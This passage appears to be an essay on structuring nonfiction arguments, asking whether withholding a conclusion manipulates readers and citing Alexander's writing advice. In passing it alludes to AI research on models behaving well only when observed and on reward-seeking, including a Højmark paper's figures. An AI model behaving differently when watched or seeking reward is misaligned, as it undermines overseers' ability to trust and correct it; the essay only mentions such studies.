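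A text can also state its claim in the title and still prepare readers for it. The title of Alexander's post "Perceptions of Required Ability Act as a Proxy for Actual Required Ability" is a claim, though few people would understand it at first sight. The post begins with an imaginary study in which researchers ask people which of their friends smoke, find that those friends get more lung cancer, and conclude that being *seen* as a smoker causes cancer. Most readers can see the mistake, which prepares them for the general principle and for a real study in which the same mistake is harder to spot.

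The o3 report could do this with the example of a student who keeps a promise only when the teacher gives marks for it. The example would help newcomers, and specialists could skip it because they would already know the result from the title.

### Whether holding back the conclusion is manipulative

Some people will object that a writer who hides a conclusion because readers might reject it manipulates those readers. Readers who knew where the argument was going might choose not to read it, or to read it more critically, and the writer has taken that choice away from them.

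*Nonfiction Writing Advice* drew a similar complaint. The first commenter called it "Dark Arts", a term for persuading people by methods that don't depend on being right. Much of the argument that followed was about Alexander's tip to use signals that readers associate with their own political side. One commenter thought this conveys a false message without lying. Alexander replied that a trigger warning on a post aimed at left-wing readers conveys something true, because he does support trigger warnings.

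That exchange suggests a reasonable test, which an order passes if it gives readers no false belief about the author or the text. "Reward-seeking, and how to detect it" passes if the post is about detecting reward-seeking. It fails if the post actually argues for halting AI development and the author hides that until the last paragraph. In later advice, Alexander describes someone who wrote an essay on a presentable subject to smuggle in the one point they cared about, and warns that readers notice. Readers who feel tricked may well trust the author less next time, even if every sentence was true.

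The other reply is to let readers choose when to see the conclusion. The writer states the question visibly and puts the answer in a clearly marked summary, which readers can skip if they want to judge the method first. This loses some of the benefit of withholding the conclusion, since the readers most likely to resist it can look at it first and start preparing objections. But a writer who wants readers to update, and not just to agree, has little reason to stop them.

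An author who states the conclusion first can also mislead readers. They could open with the 87% and the 9%, the most striking figures in the paper, and never mention the tests with mixed results. Højmark and colleagues report the mixed results in the main text. They also print vivid examples of the models' reasoning and label them "cherry-picked".
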